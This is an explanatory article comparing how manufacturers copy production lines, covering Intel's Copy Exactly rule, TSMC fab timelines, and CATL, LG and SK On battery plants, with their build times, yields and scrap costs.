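# How battery, display and drug makers copy factories, compared with chip fabs

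## What it takes to copy a production line

Copying a factory means building a second plant that makes the same product, by the same process, as one that already works. Makers of batteries, flat-panel displays, medicines and computer chips all expand this way when they can, because they already know from the working line which machines to buy, how to set them and much of what goes wrong. Even with plenty of money, a company with one good factory cannot have ten a year later, partly because of construction and partly because of what happens after the builders leave.

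The Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC is a current example. It has run its 3-nanometre process in volume since late 2022, and customers building AI systems want more of these chips than it can make. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), managers put the year's capital budget near the top of a range of $52 billion to $56 billion and named three more plants that will run the process. Volume production should start in southern Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Construction in Arizona had finished by April 2026, at least fourteen months before the planned start. The industry site SemiWiki quoted TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, as saying that there are "no shortcuts" and that a fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years to build and then one to two years to ramp up.

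### The stages of a plant's life

A new plant starts with a site and permits. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a fab needs a large plot with little ground vibration, steady water and power, skilled workers, transport, and room for suppliers nearby. This stage ends when the authorities allow construction to start. The builder then puts up the shell, meaning the building and its services, which is finished when the rooms are ready for machines. In a fab, the shell accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost, and most of the rest goes on equipment. Installing the equipment is the third stage, and it ends with the first trial output. Build time runs from the start of construction to that first output.

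Qualification is the set of tests a line must pass before the company, a customer or a regulator accepts that it makes the product to specification. A customer may insist on these tests even if it already buys the identical product from the older plant. The ramp is the period from first trial output to planned volume at planned yield, so qualification usually falls within its early months. Engineers understand a new process poorly at this point, and learning about it reduces output. Terwiesch and Bohn's *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (2001) treats learning as a series of deliberate experiments that occupy machines that could otherwise make goods for sale.

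A company can have plants at different stages of development on a single site. In January 2026, the news service Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's first Arizona fab had been in commercial production since the end of 2024. The second was awaiting volume production, the third was under construction with equipment due to be installed later in 2026, and the company was seeking a permit for a fourth.

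VerWey found that about 635 greenfield fabs (factories on sites with no earlier plant) built from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. In the United States it rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's average was 642. These figures exclude time spent on permits before construction. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports estimates that include permits and design from Exyte, a firm that builds fabs: about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte blames the longer American time on slow permits and on not building around the clock.

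Exyte's total build time for Taiwan, including permits, is shorter than VerWey's average without them. The two sets of figures cover different plants and periods, and "production" can mean a few trial wafers or a steady flow of goods. A build time is hard to interpret unless its starting and ending events are stated.

### Output, yield and doubling time

A finished plant has a nameplate capacity: the output its designers intended it to make in a year, before losses and stoppages. What it can sell is smaller:

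saleable output = nameplate capacity × uptime × yield

Uptime is the share of planned operating time in which the line actually runs. Yield is the share of units started that come out saleable. The scrap rate, the share of units or material thrown away, is only roughly one minus the yield, because a plant can lose material without losing whole units and can repair some rejects. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) counts a repaired unit as good if it passes its second inspection. A company that counts only first passes will publish a lower yield for the same line.

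Most products pass through many steps, and losses compound. If y₁ is the share of units that survive step one, y₂ the share of those that survive step two, and so on through n steps, then

overall yield = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ

Suppose a production line has ten steps and a nameplate capacity of 10 million battery cells a year. In the original factory, each step passes 99 percent of what enters it, for an overall yield of 90 percent. At 85 percent uptime, the plant sells about 7.7 million cells a year. The copy has the same machines but less practice, so each step passes only 95 percent. These small extra losses compound, reducing overall yield to 60 percent. If the new line also stops more often, cutting uptime to 60 percent, it sells 3.6 million cells a year, less than half as many as the original.

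Lécuyer's *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019), a history of manufacturing at the American chipmaker Intel, reports that in 1984 Intel's machines were in use about 20 percent of the time and its yields averaged about 50 percent. Together, these figures imply that the machines produced about a tenth of what they could in principle have made. By the early 1990s utilisation had reached 60 percent and yields more than 80 percent, which raised output to nearly half of that maximum. By this rough measure each machine produced almost five times as much as before, and Lécuyer credits both the Japanese methods that Intel adopted and a new way of copying its own factories. According to three unnamed people cited in a news report carried by CTech, Intel has in the past wanted yields above 50 percent before ramping up production, and typically makes most of its profit only once yields reach roughly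 70 to 80 percent.

Growth across a whole company or industry needs one more formula. If capacity rises from C₁ to C₂ over a time t, and grows at a steady rate, its doubling time is

T = t · ln 2 / ln(C₂/C₁)

Going from one factory to ten in a year means a doubling time of T = 0.693 / 2.303 = 0.30 years, or about three and a half months. If the company instead starts nine copies together and each takes four years to reach full output, the middle of Wei's range, the doubling time is 1.2 years, far shorter than the time each plant takes. Growth therefore depends on how many copies a company can run in parallel as well as how long each one takes, and parallel copies compete for the same machines and experienced engineers. TSMC was already pressing its suppliers to deliver equipment sooner. It also keeps the ramp of its newest process in Taiwan because that work has to stay close to the company's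 researchers.

### Copy Exactly

Intel's Copy Exactly rule is the best-documented attempt to make factories copyable. It requires a receiving factory to reproduce every detail of the original process unless that is physically impossible. Intel developed the rule because yields repeatedly fell when a process moved from the fab where engineers had developed it to another factory, then took a long time to match or beat the original level. People at Intel called the resulting yield curve the "Intel U", according to *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), an MIT thesis that Intel sponsored.

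The cause was a policy that gave the receiving factory a list of electrical and physical measurements its chips had to meet and let it choose its own equipment and methods. Engineers treated each transfer as a chance to remove the old line's faults. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing from 1985 and later led the company, described the result in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), a recorded talk. Intel had about six large plants that nominally ran the same technology but used different machines and recipes, so moving a product between them was nearly impossible. Barrett told 21 senior manufacturing managers that this would stop, and when one asked whether they could vote on it, he said yes, but that he had 22 votes, enough to overrule them all.

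Under the new rule, engineers first brought a process to high yield in a development plant that worked as a small-scale factory. The receiving sites then bought the same machines with the same options. Lécuyer recounts that Intel even specified the length of the connection to each valve and water pipe for one of them, Fab 9. In Fong's summary, Intel reasoned that identical systems with identical inputs give identical outputs. Different systems may also give matching outputs, but the odds fall as the number of inputs and interactions grows. Engineers also have far fewer places to look for the cause if a copy with the same pipes and pumps still performs badly.

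Intel checked whether its factories matched by sending teams of development and production engineers around them. After each visit, the teams listed every difference and proposed how to remove it. VLSI Research, an outside analyst firm, reported in *Intel's Overlooked Advantage* (1997) that the fabs were so alike that Intel could start a wafer (the disc of silicon that carries the chips) in one and finish it in another.

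Engineers could still change a process under the rule. They first wrote what Intel called a white paper and took it to a team with at least one member from every factory running that process. For riskier changes, a second group decided what data was needed to show that the change would not harm yield or reliability. The engineer collected the data, sometimes through a production trial of about thirty days, and a change control board gave the final approval. Every factory then made the same change at the same time. Fong counted more than 75 white papers under review each week.

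Fong also took a minor proposal through the system, which was to let a furnace's built-in rack hold the next batch of wafers while the current batch was still inside the furnace. Intel had used these racks in two earlier generations of the process, but a board member asked for evidence that waiting wafers did not collect extra dust, and nobody could find any on file. Fong ran a test and found no significant difference. Then an engineer worried that heat from the furnace might grow a layer of oxide on the waiting wafers, and a second test, on 25 wafers, found none. The board approved the change only after that test. The episode illustrates how much checking Copy Exactly can require for even a small change. It also revealed some tacit knowledge, which is know-how that skilled people use but have not written down. Engineers had relied on the racks for years without recording why they were safe.

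Terwiesch and Xu worked out when the price is worth paying. In simplified notation, their model makes a factory's knowledge of its current recipe, K, change as

dK/dt = aL − bP

where L is the effort put into learning, P is the rate at which engineers alter the process, a measures how easily the process can be learned and b how badly each alteration disrupts what people already know. Yield rises with K. Alterations lower the cost of processing a unit, but they also make part of the old knowledge useless. Suppose a change cuts the processing cost by 5 percent and drags yield from 80 to 70 percent. The cost of each good unit is the processing cost divided by yield, so it goes up by almost 9 percent. When K starts low, the best policy in the model is to change nothing for a while, even if changes are free. The freeze pays most for processes that are hard to learn and easily upset, and for products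 with short lives and steeply rising demand. Chips in the 1990s met every one of these conditions. A forgiving process with years of sales ahead of it meets few of them.

Intel reported good results from Copy Exactly. Chipmakers of the period named each generation of technology after the width of its finest features, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blamed engineers' uncontrolled innovation for limiting output when Intel moved its 1 micron technology into manufacturing, and reported that Copy Exactly raised output when Intel transferred and ramped the 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 micron generations. Terwiesch and Xu find the same pattern when they compare the 1 micron ramp, Intel's last without the rule, with the 0.5 micron ramp. Yield dipped after the 1 micron transfer but continued along the development fab's curve after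 the 0.5 micron transfer. By Lécuyer's account, receiving plants matched the development plant's yield almost at once, instead of taking two years as before.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Intel or from people close to it. Gasser worked there, the Intel Foundation helped to pay for Terwiesch and Xu's research, and Lécuyer relies heavily on interviews with Intel managers. In the same years, Intel also cleaned up its factories, automated them and trained its engineers in statistical process control, so some of the improvement would probably have come without Copy Exactly. The Japanese chipmakers that Intel was chasing let each plant run its own process, and they still increased production slightly faster than Intel did, by raising yields quickly once production began. Copy Exactly looks like a good cure for the Intel U, but it was clearly not the only way to increase production quickly.

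### Looser kinds of copying

Most manufacturers copy less strictly. One common approach is to repeat the design with newer machines and fixes for known faults. Most of Intel's competitors knew about Copy Exactly but preferred this approach, according to Terwiesch and Xu. A drawback of Intel's rule was that it had to fill new factories with old equipment, and a marketing director at one equipment vendor complained that Intel used some of the most outdated tools in the business. But improving the design risks a new Intel U at every site, which is deeper the more the improvements disturb the process.

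A company can also transfer a specification. The sending site hands over documents that specify the product and how to make it, and the receiving site works out how to do that with its own equipment. Drug makers often do this and call the organised handover a technology transfer. But documents leave things out, and a process can behave differently at another scale. Terwiesch and Xu point out that a chemist who wants 10 kilograms of a substance instead of 10 grams cannot just multiply every instruction by a thousand. They also cite earlier research on drug companies whose yields fell when they moved complex products out of the laboratory, where highly trained staff had made small batches on very precise equipment.

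The remaining option is to buy a ready-made line from an equipment supplier, which installs and tunes it. The buyer also gets the know-how the supplier has gained from seeing its machines run in many factories. Even Intel relied on its suppliers' knowledge in the 1980s, when it had them maintain its tools and paid them a bonus if the machines ran more of the time. Its co-founder Gordon Moore admitted that the suppliers understood the tools better than Intel did. A ready-made line can save a newcomer years of work on equipment, but it helps less with whatever is peculiar to the newcomer's own product, and the supplier can sell the same line to a rival.

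### Copying speed and forecasts of AI

Some forecasters of AI's economic effects expect that after a large advance in AI, automated factories would build more automated factories and physical output would grow ever faster. How fast it grew would depend heavily on how long one factory takes to produce another. If each plant produces one more every four years, the number of plants doubles every four years. AI might shorten this cycle a great deal where the delay comes from a shortage of engineers or slow diagnosis of faults, but much less where it comes from waiting for a permit, a delivery or the end of a long test. Factories that people have already copied are one of the few sources of evidence on how much of the delay is of each kind.

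## CATL's battery plants in China, Germany and Hungary

The Chinese company Contemporary Amperex Technology, or CATL, makes more lithium-ion batteries than any other firm, and it expands by copying its own plants. At the end of 2024 it counted eleven large manufacturing bases in China and two in Europe. Because the company and its technology stay the same, comparing these plants shows fairly clearly how much location affects how quickly a plant can be copied.

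### How a lithium-ion cell is made

A cell has two electrodes, a cathode and an anode. A thin porous sheet called the separator keeps them apart, and a liquid, the electrolyte, carries lithium ions between them. To make a cell, machines first mix powdered electrode material into a slurry and coat it onto metal foil, aluminium for the cathode and copper for the anode. The coated foil goes through ovens that dry it, then between rollers that press the coating to an even density. Cutters slit the foil into strips, and a winding machine rolls a cathode strip and an anode strip together with a separator between them.

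The line presses the roll again, X-rays it, welds on its connections and slides it into a metal can. It then welds the lid shut, tests for leaks and bakes the cell under vacuum to remove moisture. After filling, the cell stands while the electrolyte soaks in. During the first charge, called formation, a protective film grows on the anode, and gas comes off that the line has to release before it tops up the electrolyte and seals the filling hole. The finished cell then stands again, a step called ageing, so that testers can see whether the voltage drops faster than it should. They also measure how much charge each cell holds and grade it. Another part of the plant joins cells into modules, and modules into the packs that go into cars.

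Most of the opportunities to ruin a cell come before it is filled with electrolyte. If the coating is slightly too thick in one spot, the roll is wound slightly out of line or a weld is weak, the cell may hold too little charge. A speck of metal from a cutting blade can cause a short circuit inside the cell. CATL does much of its inspection at these steps. CATL (2022), a release about its plant in Yibin, Sichuan province, described software that controls the coating to within microns and milligrams, and cameras used to detect faults in winding and welding.

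The later steps are slow for physical reasons. The liquid electrolyte takes time to soak into the tightly rolled electrodes, and a slow leak of charge can be detected only after a long wait. Measuring capacity requires fully charging and discharging the cell, which takes six hours if each takes three. CATL (2023), writing about its plant in Liyang, Jiangsu province, called capacity testing a bottleneck that takes up a major part of the manufacturing time and uses nearly half of the line's energy.

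A factory can maintain its output despite slow steps by buying more racks and chargers. If it makes 100,000 cells a day and each one spends ten days in soaking, formation, ageing and testing, it needs room for a million cells at once but still ships 100,000 a day. The wait does slow learning, though. If the coating machine drifts out of adjustment and the fault appears only at the end of the ten days, the factory has already made another million suspect cells. An engineer who must see the result of one adjustment before trying the next gets about nine tries in three months.

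Even these waits can be shortened somewhat. At Liyang, CATL shortened the capacity test by using software to estimate part of each cell's capacity from production data, so the plant no longer has to measure all of it. The software presumably has to be trained on cells that went through the full test, so a new plant making a new product would benefit least from it during the ramp.

### What CATL repeats and what it changes

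At an industry event in Munich in December 2022, Matthias Zentgraf, CATL's president for Europe, said there was "no room for experimenting" at the company's first German plant. He said CATL was "copying and pasting the production line", using technology already running in China, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *CATL’s German plant starts battery cell production*. CATL also uses one quality management system at all its bases. It says the system has more than 7,000 control points at critical production stages.

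The building is harder to copy because a cell plant has to keep dust and humidity within tight limits whatever the local climate. Zentgraf said that CATL was also improving the connections between lines and simplifying processes, so even the German plant was not a copy in Intel's strict sense. For later plants abroad, CATL designed small, standardised, modular buildings to shorten construction, and lines that can switch between products more cheaply. It also automated more work to increase output per employee.

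Inside China, new plants have had more freedom to improve on old ones. The World Economic Forum's Global Lighthouse Network is a list of factories that the Forum regards as leaders in using new manufacturing technology. CATL's headquarters plant in Ningde joined in 2021, followed by its plants in Yibin in 2022 and Liyang in 2023. The Forum wrote that CATL had built Yibin's systems on Ningde's digital ones, and credited Yibin with 17 percent higher line speed and 14 percent less yield loss.

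The 14 percent cut in lost cells would add little to output. If the original line loses 10 percent of its cells (an assumed figure), the cut would raise yield from 90 to 91.4 percent. With the extra speed, the new line would produce about 19 percent more sellable cells, and nearly all of that gain would come from speed.

Factories apply to join the network, so the figures come from the companies themselves. The Forum also did not give a baseline. It seems to be comparing Yibin with Ningde, which would mean the copy outperformed the original, the opposite of what happened at Intel before Copy Exactly. But it could also be comparing Yibin with its own early months, and it did not say how long Yibin took to reach these levels.

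Liyang's figures are more dramatic but harder to use. The Forum listed a 320 percent increase in output, 33 percent lower manufacturing costs and 99 percent fewer quality defects, and said that the plant now measured defects per billion instead of per million. Running the same machines better can hardly have more than quadrupled output, so the increase probably includes new lines. A 99 percent cut in defects is a hundredfold improvement, for instance from one per million to ten per billion, whereas the change of units suggests a thousandfold one. The defect rate is also different from yield. CATL presents it as the rate at which single cells fail, whereas yield falls every time an inspector catches a bad cell, so a line can scrap many cells and still ship almost faultless ones.

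CATL said in 2022 that it was trying to reproduce the Yibin plant's methods at all 13 of its bases. It seems to let one plant change first and the others catch up, at least in China, whereas Intel changed all its factories at once. CATL's stricter approach in Germany fits Terwiesch and Xu's model, in which changes to a process do the most harm where people know the process least.

### Thuringia

CATL's first plant outside China is in Arnstadt, in the German state of Thuringia. The company announced it in 2018 as part of a deal with BMW, according to InsideEVs' *CATL Starts Series Production Of EV Battery Cells In Germany*. CATL broke ground in 2019, according to its release about the plant's permit (CATL, 2022). It bought an existing building for assembling modules and built a new one for making cells.

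CATL's German plant started by making modules in the third quarter of 2021. autoevolution's *CATL Has Started Making Batteries In Germany* reports that they contained cells imported from China, which let the plant start work before it could make its own. On 4 April 2022 the state allowed CATL to make up to 8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of cells a year, enough for about 130,000 cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. CATL was already installing machines by then. The first cells came off a line in December 2022, and CATL (2022) announced that they had passed every test it requires of its products worldwide. The test results are good evidence of the cells' quality, but they don't show how many cells the line scrapped in the process.

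The plant therefore took three to four years to go from the start of construction to its first cells, depending on when in 2019 work began. CATL described the December cells as series production, so the first trial output, which usually marks the end of build time, may have come a little earlier.

To start the line, CATL flew in workers who had run one before. Eurofound's *CATL, Business expansion in Germany* (2023), a factsheet from an EU agency that tracks large changes in employment, records 400 skilled Chinese workers supporting 600 German colleagues on a single 500-metre line, with five more lines to follow. Two experienced workers for every three local ones is a lot of help for a line meant to be a straight copy, which suggests that a large part of the process could not be put into documents or software. While these 400 people were in Germany, they could not start up a plant elsewhere.

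The German plant was also slow to ramp up. Zentgraf's top priority for 2023 was to reach full capacity, but at the end of 2024 CATL still classed its overseas capacity as ramping up, and its only overseas cell capacity was in Thuringia. The plant made its first annual profit in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *CATL’s Hungary Plant Starts Trial Production of Battery Cells* (2026).

### Debrecen

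In August 2022, CATL announced a much larger plant at Debrecen in eastern Hungary. It planned 100 GWh of annual capacity in three phases, at a cost of about €7.3 billion. The first phase was to have 34 GWh, more than four times what the German permit initially allowed.

The dates for Debrecen are clearer than those for Thuringia. Evertiq's *CATL starts trial cell production in Debrecen* (2026) reports that construction of the first cell hall began in summer 2023 and that CATL had fitted it out by spring 2026. The hall received its occupancy permit in August 2026, and trial production started on two lines on 22 September, 37 to 39 months after construction began. Before its Hong Kong share listing in May 2025, CATL still expected production to begin that year, so it started at least nine months late.

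As in Germany, modules came before cells. The site has made them since autumn 2024 and had turned out 537,000 by September 2026.

In early August, weeks before the trial run, routine health checks found raised exposure to nickel, a metal used in many cathodes, in nine workers. According to CATL's account in Népszava's *Vizsgálja a CATL a dolgozóinál kimutatott fokozott nikkelterhelés forrását* (2026), the company told the authorities, who inspected the plant three times between 11 and 25 August. CATL said they found some shortcomings in protective equipment, which it quickly fixed, and no occupational health problem on the last visit. Simon (2026), however, reported in *Leállították a debreceni CATL három üzemét, kilenc dolgozónál fokozott nikkelterhelést mutattak ki* that three units had stopped and that the company had not provided adequate protection. Yicai Global reports that the Hungarian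 government also announced it would suspend simplified licensing for what it called "illegal battery plants".

As of 1 October 2026, CATL had still not said when series production would start. It had originally allowed up to 64 months to build all three phases, and the first two lines began trials 49 months after the announcement.

### The same company in China

Complete timelines for CATL's Chinese plants are harder to establish. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *CATL breaks ground on Shandong battery manufacturing plant in Yanzhou, China* dates the groundbreaking at Jining to 24 December 2022. CATL listed Jining among its manufacturing bases at the end of 2024, which would mean a build time of at most two years. But it also listed Debrecen, which then made only modules, so the listing does not prove that Jining was producing cells.

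S&P Global AutoTechInsight also reported that a plant CATL runs with the carmaker Geely in Yibin had begun production, with a planned first phase of 15 GWh. CATL announced this on 19 December 2022, two days before it announced the first cells from its German plant, which had taken years to reach a smaller initial capacity. CATL's total capacity, nearly all of it in China, grew from 390 GWh a year in 2022 to 676 GWh a year in 2024.

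| Plant | Construction began | First cells | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thuringia, Germany | 2019 | December 2022, series production | 3 to 4 years |
| Debrecen, Hungary | Summer 2023 | 22 September 2026, trial production on two lines | 37 to 39 months |
| Jining, China | 24 December 2022 | By the end of 2024, if the plant was then making cells | At most 24 months |

The one general figure for China comes from an AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin Global's *CATL’s Bet on Europe Shows Challenges of Recreating Supply Chains Abroad* (2025). According to the digest, Chinese plants typically take 12 to 18 months, and European ones often take more than three times as long. The Jining dates are compatible with this range but do not confirm it, and the digest does not define the start or end of the period. Taken at face value, the range would put Thuringia and Debrecen at about two to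 four times the Chinese build time. Debrecen would exceed triple only when compared with the fastest Chinese builds.

### Where the extra time went

At Debrecen, putting up the hall and filling it with machines took about 33 months of a total of roughly 38. That is long even compared with chip fabs, which in VerWey's sample reached production after about 22 months on average. At the end of 2024, about a year and a half after work on the hall began, CATL had invested €0.7 billion of the €2.7 billion planned for the first phase, so the plant probably still lacked most of its machines. On the Caixin figure, a Chinese plant would have been finished in that time.

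It is less clear why this stage was so slow. According to the Caixin digest, machinery, skilled staff and suppliers are all harder to get in Europe, and safety and environmental rules add delay, but it doesn't estimate how many months each of these adds. The size of the project and the product may also have mattered. The digest mentions plans to make large cylindrical cells for BMW at Debrecen, and a line for a different kind of cell is not a simple copy. CATL claims to have learned from Thuringia how to shorten construction abroad, but Debrecen was not noticeably quicker, even though the pandemic hit midway through Thuringia's construction.

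Permits explain less of the build time than the disputes in Hungary might suggest. Four to six months passed there between the end of fitting-out and the first trial cells, and some of that time may have been spent testing machines. The nickel inspections can have delayed the plant by only weeks. Work on the cell hall began 10 to 12 months after the announcement, but that period falls outside build time and will have included design and site preparation. In Thuringia the permit arrived eight months before the first cells, while machines were still being installed, and CATL called the authorities' cooperation exemplary. Permit conditions could still have slowed the builders in either country, but there is no way to tell from these dates.

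The shortage of experienced staff probably lengthened the ramp more than construction did, since the 400 Chinese workers came to Thuringia to start a line that was already in place. A lack of nearby suppliers can also slow a ramp. A plant can start with imported materials, as Thuringia did with imported cells, but faults in deliveries then take longer to fix. In Roland Berger's *Interview with CATL CEO Robin Zeng on global battery innovation* (2025), Zeng said that a first batch of suppliers had settled around the German plant. Thuringia's economy minister had said almost exactly that in CATL's April 2022 release about the permit, so Zeng's remark does not suggest that many more had followed. According to the Caixin digest, several of CATL's long-standing suppliers are building in Hungary and elsewhere in Europe, but they are more cautious than CATL about committing large sums.

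Weak demand is the hardest cause to confirm or rule out. CATL's total battery sales rose by nearly 40 percent in 2025, to 661 GWh, while the Debrecen plant was being fitted out, according to CATL's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). In 2024, however, CATL had used only 76 percent of its capacity. With that much spare capacity in its Chinese plants, it could keep supplying European carmakers from China, so a late start in Hungary hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with no other factory.

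## Yield and scrap at Korean battery plants in Europe and the United States

CATL's tests in Thuringia showed that the plant's first cells were good, but not how many cells the line had scrapped to make them. More is known about the overseas plants of the South Korean makers LG and SK On, from earnings calls, conference remarks and leaks to the South Korean trade press. Some of their copied plants scrapped a fifth or more of their cells before their yields improved.

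### Why a new line scraps so much

Fraunhofer's *Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production*, a white paper by German battery researchers, compiles scrap rates from six sources. On average, plants scrap 96 percent of their output at the start of production and 29 percent in the first year. The rate falls to 18 percent in the second year, 15 in the third, 10 in the fourth and 9 in the fifth. These averages are only a rough guide, because the sources probably don't all count scrap in the same way and other published, undated figures range from 4 to 30 percent.

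Making a car battery cell takes up to 140 steps. If losses were spread evenly over 140 steps, 29 percent scrap would mean losing about one unit in 400 at each step, and 9 percent about one in 1,500.

Losses vary between production steps, and Fraunhofer rates mixing and coating among the riskiest. A modern coating machine runs at 60 to 80 metres a minute, so an hour on the wrong setting ruins about four kilometres of electrode. Operators therefore start slowly and speed up in stages. But faster foil spends less time in the dryer, so a coating that dried properly at half speed may not dry at full speed. At each stage the crew has to find new settings for the pump, coating head, air flow and temperature, all of which affect one another. Some electrode faults show up only when the finished cell is first charged, and the plant then loses a good can, separator and electrolyte as well.

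Scrap falls as engineers learn which settings cause which faults. Fraunhofer recommends a catalogue of defects at each machine, with pictures and likely causes, and software that traces a bad cell back to the step that spoiled it. The software is most useful before the line runs well, but it needs data from a running line. Experienced people can diagnose faults while that data is lacking, but they are scarce in Europe. Most specialists in cell production come from Japan, China and South Korea, so the person who recognises a fault may not share a language with the person at the machine.

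An established company starts with a better catalogue than a newcomer such as Sweden's Northvolt, but Fraunhofer applies its figures for scrap and delay even to Asian manufacturers that try to copy their factories "almost one-to-one in Europe".

### What ten points of yield cost

Fraunhofer modelled a German plant that makes 40 GWh of nickel-rich cells a year and estimated that each percentage point of scrap costs it about €10 million a year. One percent of the plant's output is 400,000 kilowatt-hours, so the loss is about €25 per kilowatt-hour scrapped. Fraunhofer assumed that the plant can sell its scrap for 70 percent of the price of good cells. The loss is therefore 30 percent of the cell price, which implies a price of about €83 per kilowatt-hour.

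That looks like a generous price for scrap. Suppose instead that the materials cost €60 per kilowatt-hour and a recycler pays half of that (both assumed figures). The cost of ten points then depends on whether the plant has customers for everything it can make:

with spare capacity: 4 million × (€60 − €30) = €120 million a year

with every good cell sold: 4 million × (€83 − €30) = €212 million a year

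A plant with spare capacity can replace bad cells by making more, so it loses mainly materials, whereas a plant at full capacity loses the sale.

Delaying the start until the line improves is also expensive. Fraunhofer estimates that a late start loses the same plant €1.1 million in profit a day. Running it at full output with 30 percent scrap costs about €0.9 million a day, so on these figures opening with that much scrap is slightly cheaper than waiting. Engineers also learn much faster once the line is running.

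### LG near Wrocław

LG Chem, whose battery business later became LG Energy Solution, announced in October 2016 that it had started building a plant at Kobierzyce, near Wrocław in south-western Poland, according to Electric Cars Report's *LG Chem breaks ground for EV battery plant in Poland* (2016). In late November 2018, Argus' *LG Chem to expand Polish EV battery production* (2018) described the plant as less than a year old, so it opened between 13 and 25 months after construction began, which is quick for Europe.

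LG set up and tested the production lines in South Korea, then shipped them to Poland, according to *Charging Up the Car Industry*. The article appeared in the magazine of Porsche's consulting arm, which LG had hired to help with the plant. Testing a line at home lets engineers find faulty machines while the people who know them best are nearby. It can't test the air in the new building, the local crew, or whether every setting will still work after the move. The plant makes soft-cased pouch cells in fifteen production stages with more than 1,500 defined process parameters.

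In October 2019 the plant's yield was still in the 70 percent range, according to people who spoke to the Korean trade publication TheElec. The plant was between one and two years old, an age at which the average plant in Fraunhofer's data had a higher yield. LG told investors in February 2020 that the yield had been improving since 2019 and should be normal in the second half of the year (Hwang, *LG Chem "Improving Yield at Poland Plant"*). Then the pandemic kept experienced Korean staff from travelling. Those already in Poland extended their stays, and others helped remotely.

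In August 2020 LG sent a task force to reorganise the plant over four months. TheElec reported that the task force was meant to secure a stable yield, clear excess stock and make better use of resources. LG also installed more automated equipment to replace operators, whom it had found hard to hire and train, and disposed of leftover equipment and waste slurry. Later that year the yield was close to 90 percent, and the fourth line, which made cells for Volkswagen, was above 90 percent. TheElec gave no separate yields for the fifth and sixth lines, which supplied Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche.

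LG credited the task force and said yields had risen faster than it expected. The task force probably deserves only part of the credit, because yield on the Volkswagen line was already rising when the team arrived, and LG had predicted in February that the plant would be back to normal at about this time.

Rapid expansion may also have made the earlier figures look worse than the lines really were. In November 2018 LG's board approved $571 million, about 63 percent more than it had spent on the original factory, to triple the plant's output by April 2021. By 2020 the site had seven lines with a combined capacity of 40 GWh a year. Each new line starts with high scrap and pulls down the plant's average yield. If three mature lines yield 90 percent and three new ones of the same size yield 60 percent, the plant as a whole yields 75 percent.

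Three years later LG's technology chief, Youngjoon Shin, gave another explanation. In Bloomberg's *European Workers Not as Diligent as Koreans, LG Energy Says* (2023), Shin said LG had struggled to raise both speed and quality in Poland, and that Polish workers felt less ownership of their work than Koreans did. "They are not good at handling something that we didn't give instructions for," he told a conference in Seoul. He also admitted that LG "didn't understand the culture of Poland at first".

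Shin gave no figures comparing the two workforces. His complaint about instructions would also be expected if the process depends on tacit knowledge. An operator in South Korea can work beside people who have run such lines for years, whereas most of those hired near Wrocław had presumably never seen one. TheElec's sources described the same difficulty as one of hiring and training, and the Porsche article mentioned language and cultural differences. Porsche's consultants also concluded that better maintenance could raise output by 14 percent without extra resources. They had an interest in that conclusion, but it suggests that stopped machines were also reducing LG's output considerably.

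The rise in yield from the 70s to nearly 90 percent is evidence against local attitudes being the main obstacle, since the plant was still in Poland and still employed thousands of people there. The evidence is imperfect because LG automated some of the operators' work during the same months. Inexperience and very fast growth seem to explain more of the trouble than a lack of diligence does. Automation, LG's remedy, would help in either case. "We think plants should be run by programs, not by humans," Shin said, although LG was then planning to add about 1,000 people to the plant's 7,000 as it expanded from 70 to 100 GWh.

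### SK On in Hungary and Georgia

SK On, which split off from SK Innovation in 2021, has built enough similar plants to allow a rough comparison of earlier and later ones. It broke ground on its first plant at Komárom, in northern Hungary, in March 2018, according to Evertiq's *SK Innovation to build third Hungarian battery plant*. Production began there about two years later, in the first quarter of 2020, according to InsideEVs. A second plant followed at Komárom, then two at Commerce in the US state of Georgia, and a much larger one at Iváncsa, south of Budapest.

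| Plant | Annual capacity | Start of production | What SK On or its parent said about yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komárom 1 | 7.5 GWh | First quarter of 2020 | No separate figure |
| Georgia 1 | 10 GWh | Late 2021 or early 2022 | "Stabilizing" in November 2022 |
| Komárom 2 | 10 GWh | 2022 | "Stabilizing" in November 2022 |
| Georgia 2 | 12 GWh | Fourth quarter of 2022 | No separate figure |
| Iváncsa | 30 GWh planned | Second quarter of 2024 | Above 90 percent after three months |

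The word "stabilizing" comes from the earnings call covered by Choi (2022), in *SK On, Stable Yield and Operation Rate*, when Georgia 1 had been running for most of a year. But in January 2023 SK On dropped plans for a factory in Turkey, and industry sources quoted in KED Global's *Korea's SK On scraps $3.2 bn Turkey EV battery factory plan* suggested that one reason was the Hungarian operation's failure to cut its defect rate quickly. High interest rates and expensive electricity also made the project less attractive.

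KED Global's *Korean battery maker SK On expects business turnaround in H2* (2024) cites officials as saying that yields at SK On's plants in South Korea and abroad had risen from below 80 percent to over 90 percent by April 2024. The officials did not say when yields had been below 80 percent or which plants had improved most. If a plant starts the same number of cells, raising its yield from 80 to 90 percent gives it 12.5 percent more cells to sell and halves the number it scraps.

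Iváncsa is the best evidence that SK On had learned to copy its plants more quickly. Construction began in the third quarter of 2021 and commercial operation in the second quarter of 2024. According to Asia Economy's *A New 'SK Road' in Hungary... SK On Battery Plant Sailing Smoothly*, yield passed 90 percent three months after operation began, compared with the usual six. SK On attributed this to know-how from Komárom and extensive use of the latest equipment and automation.

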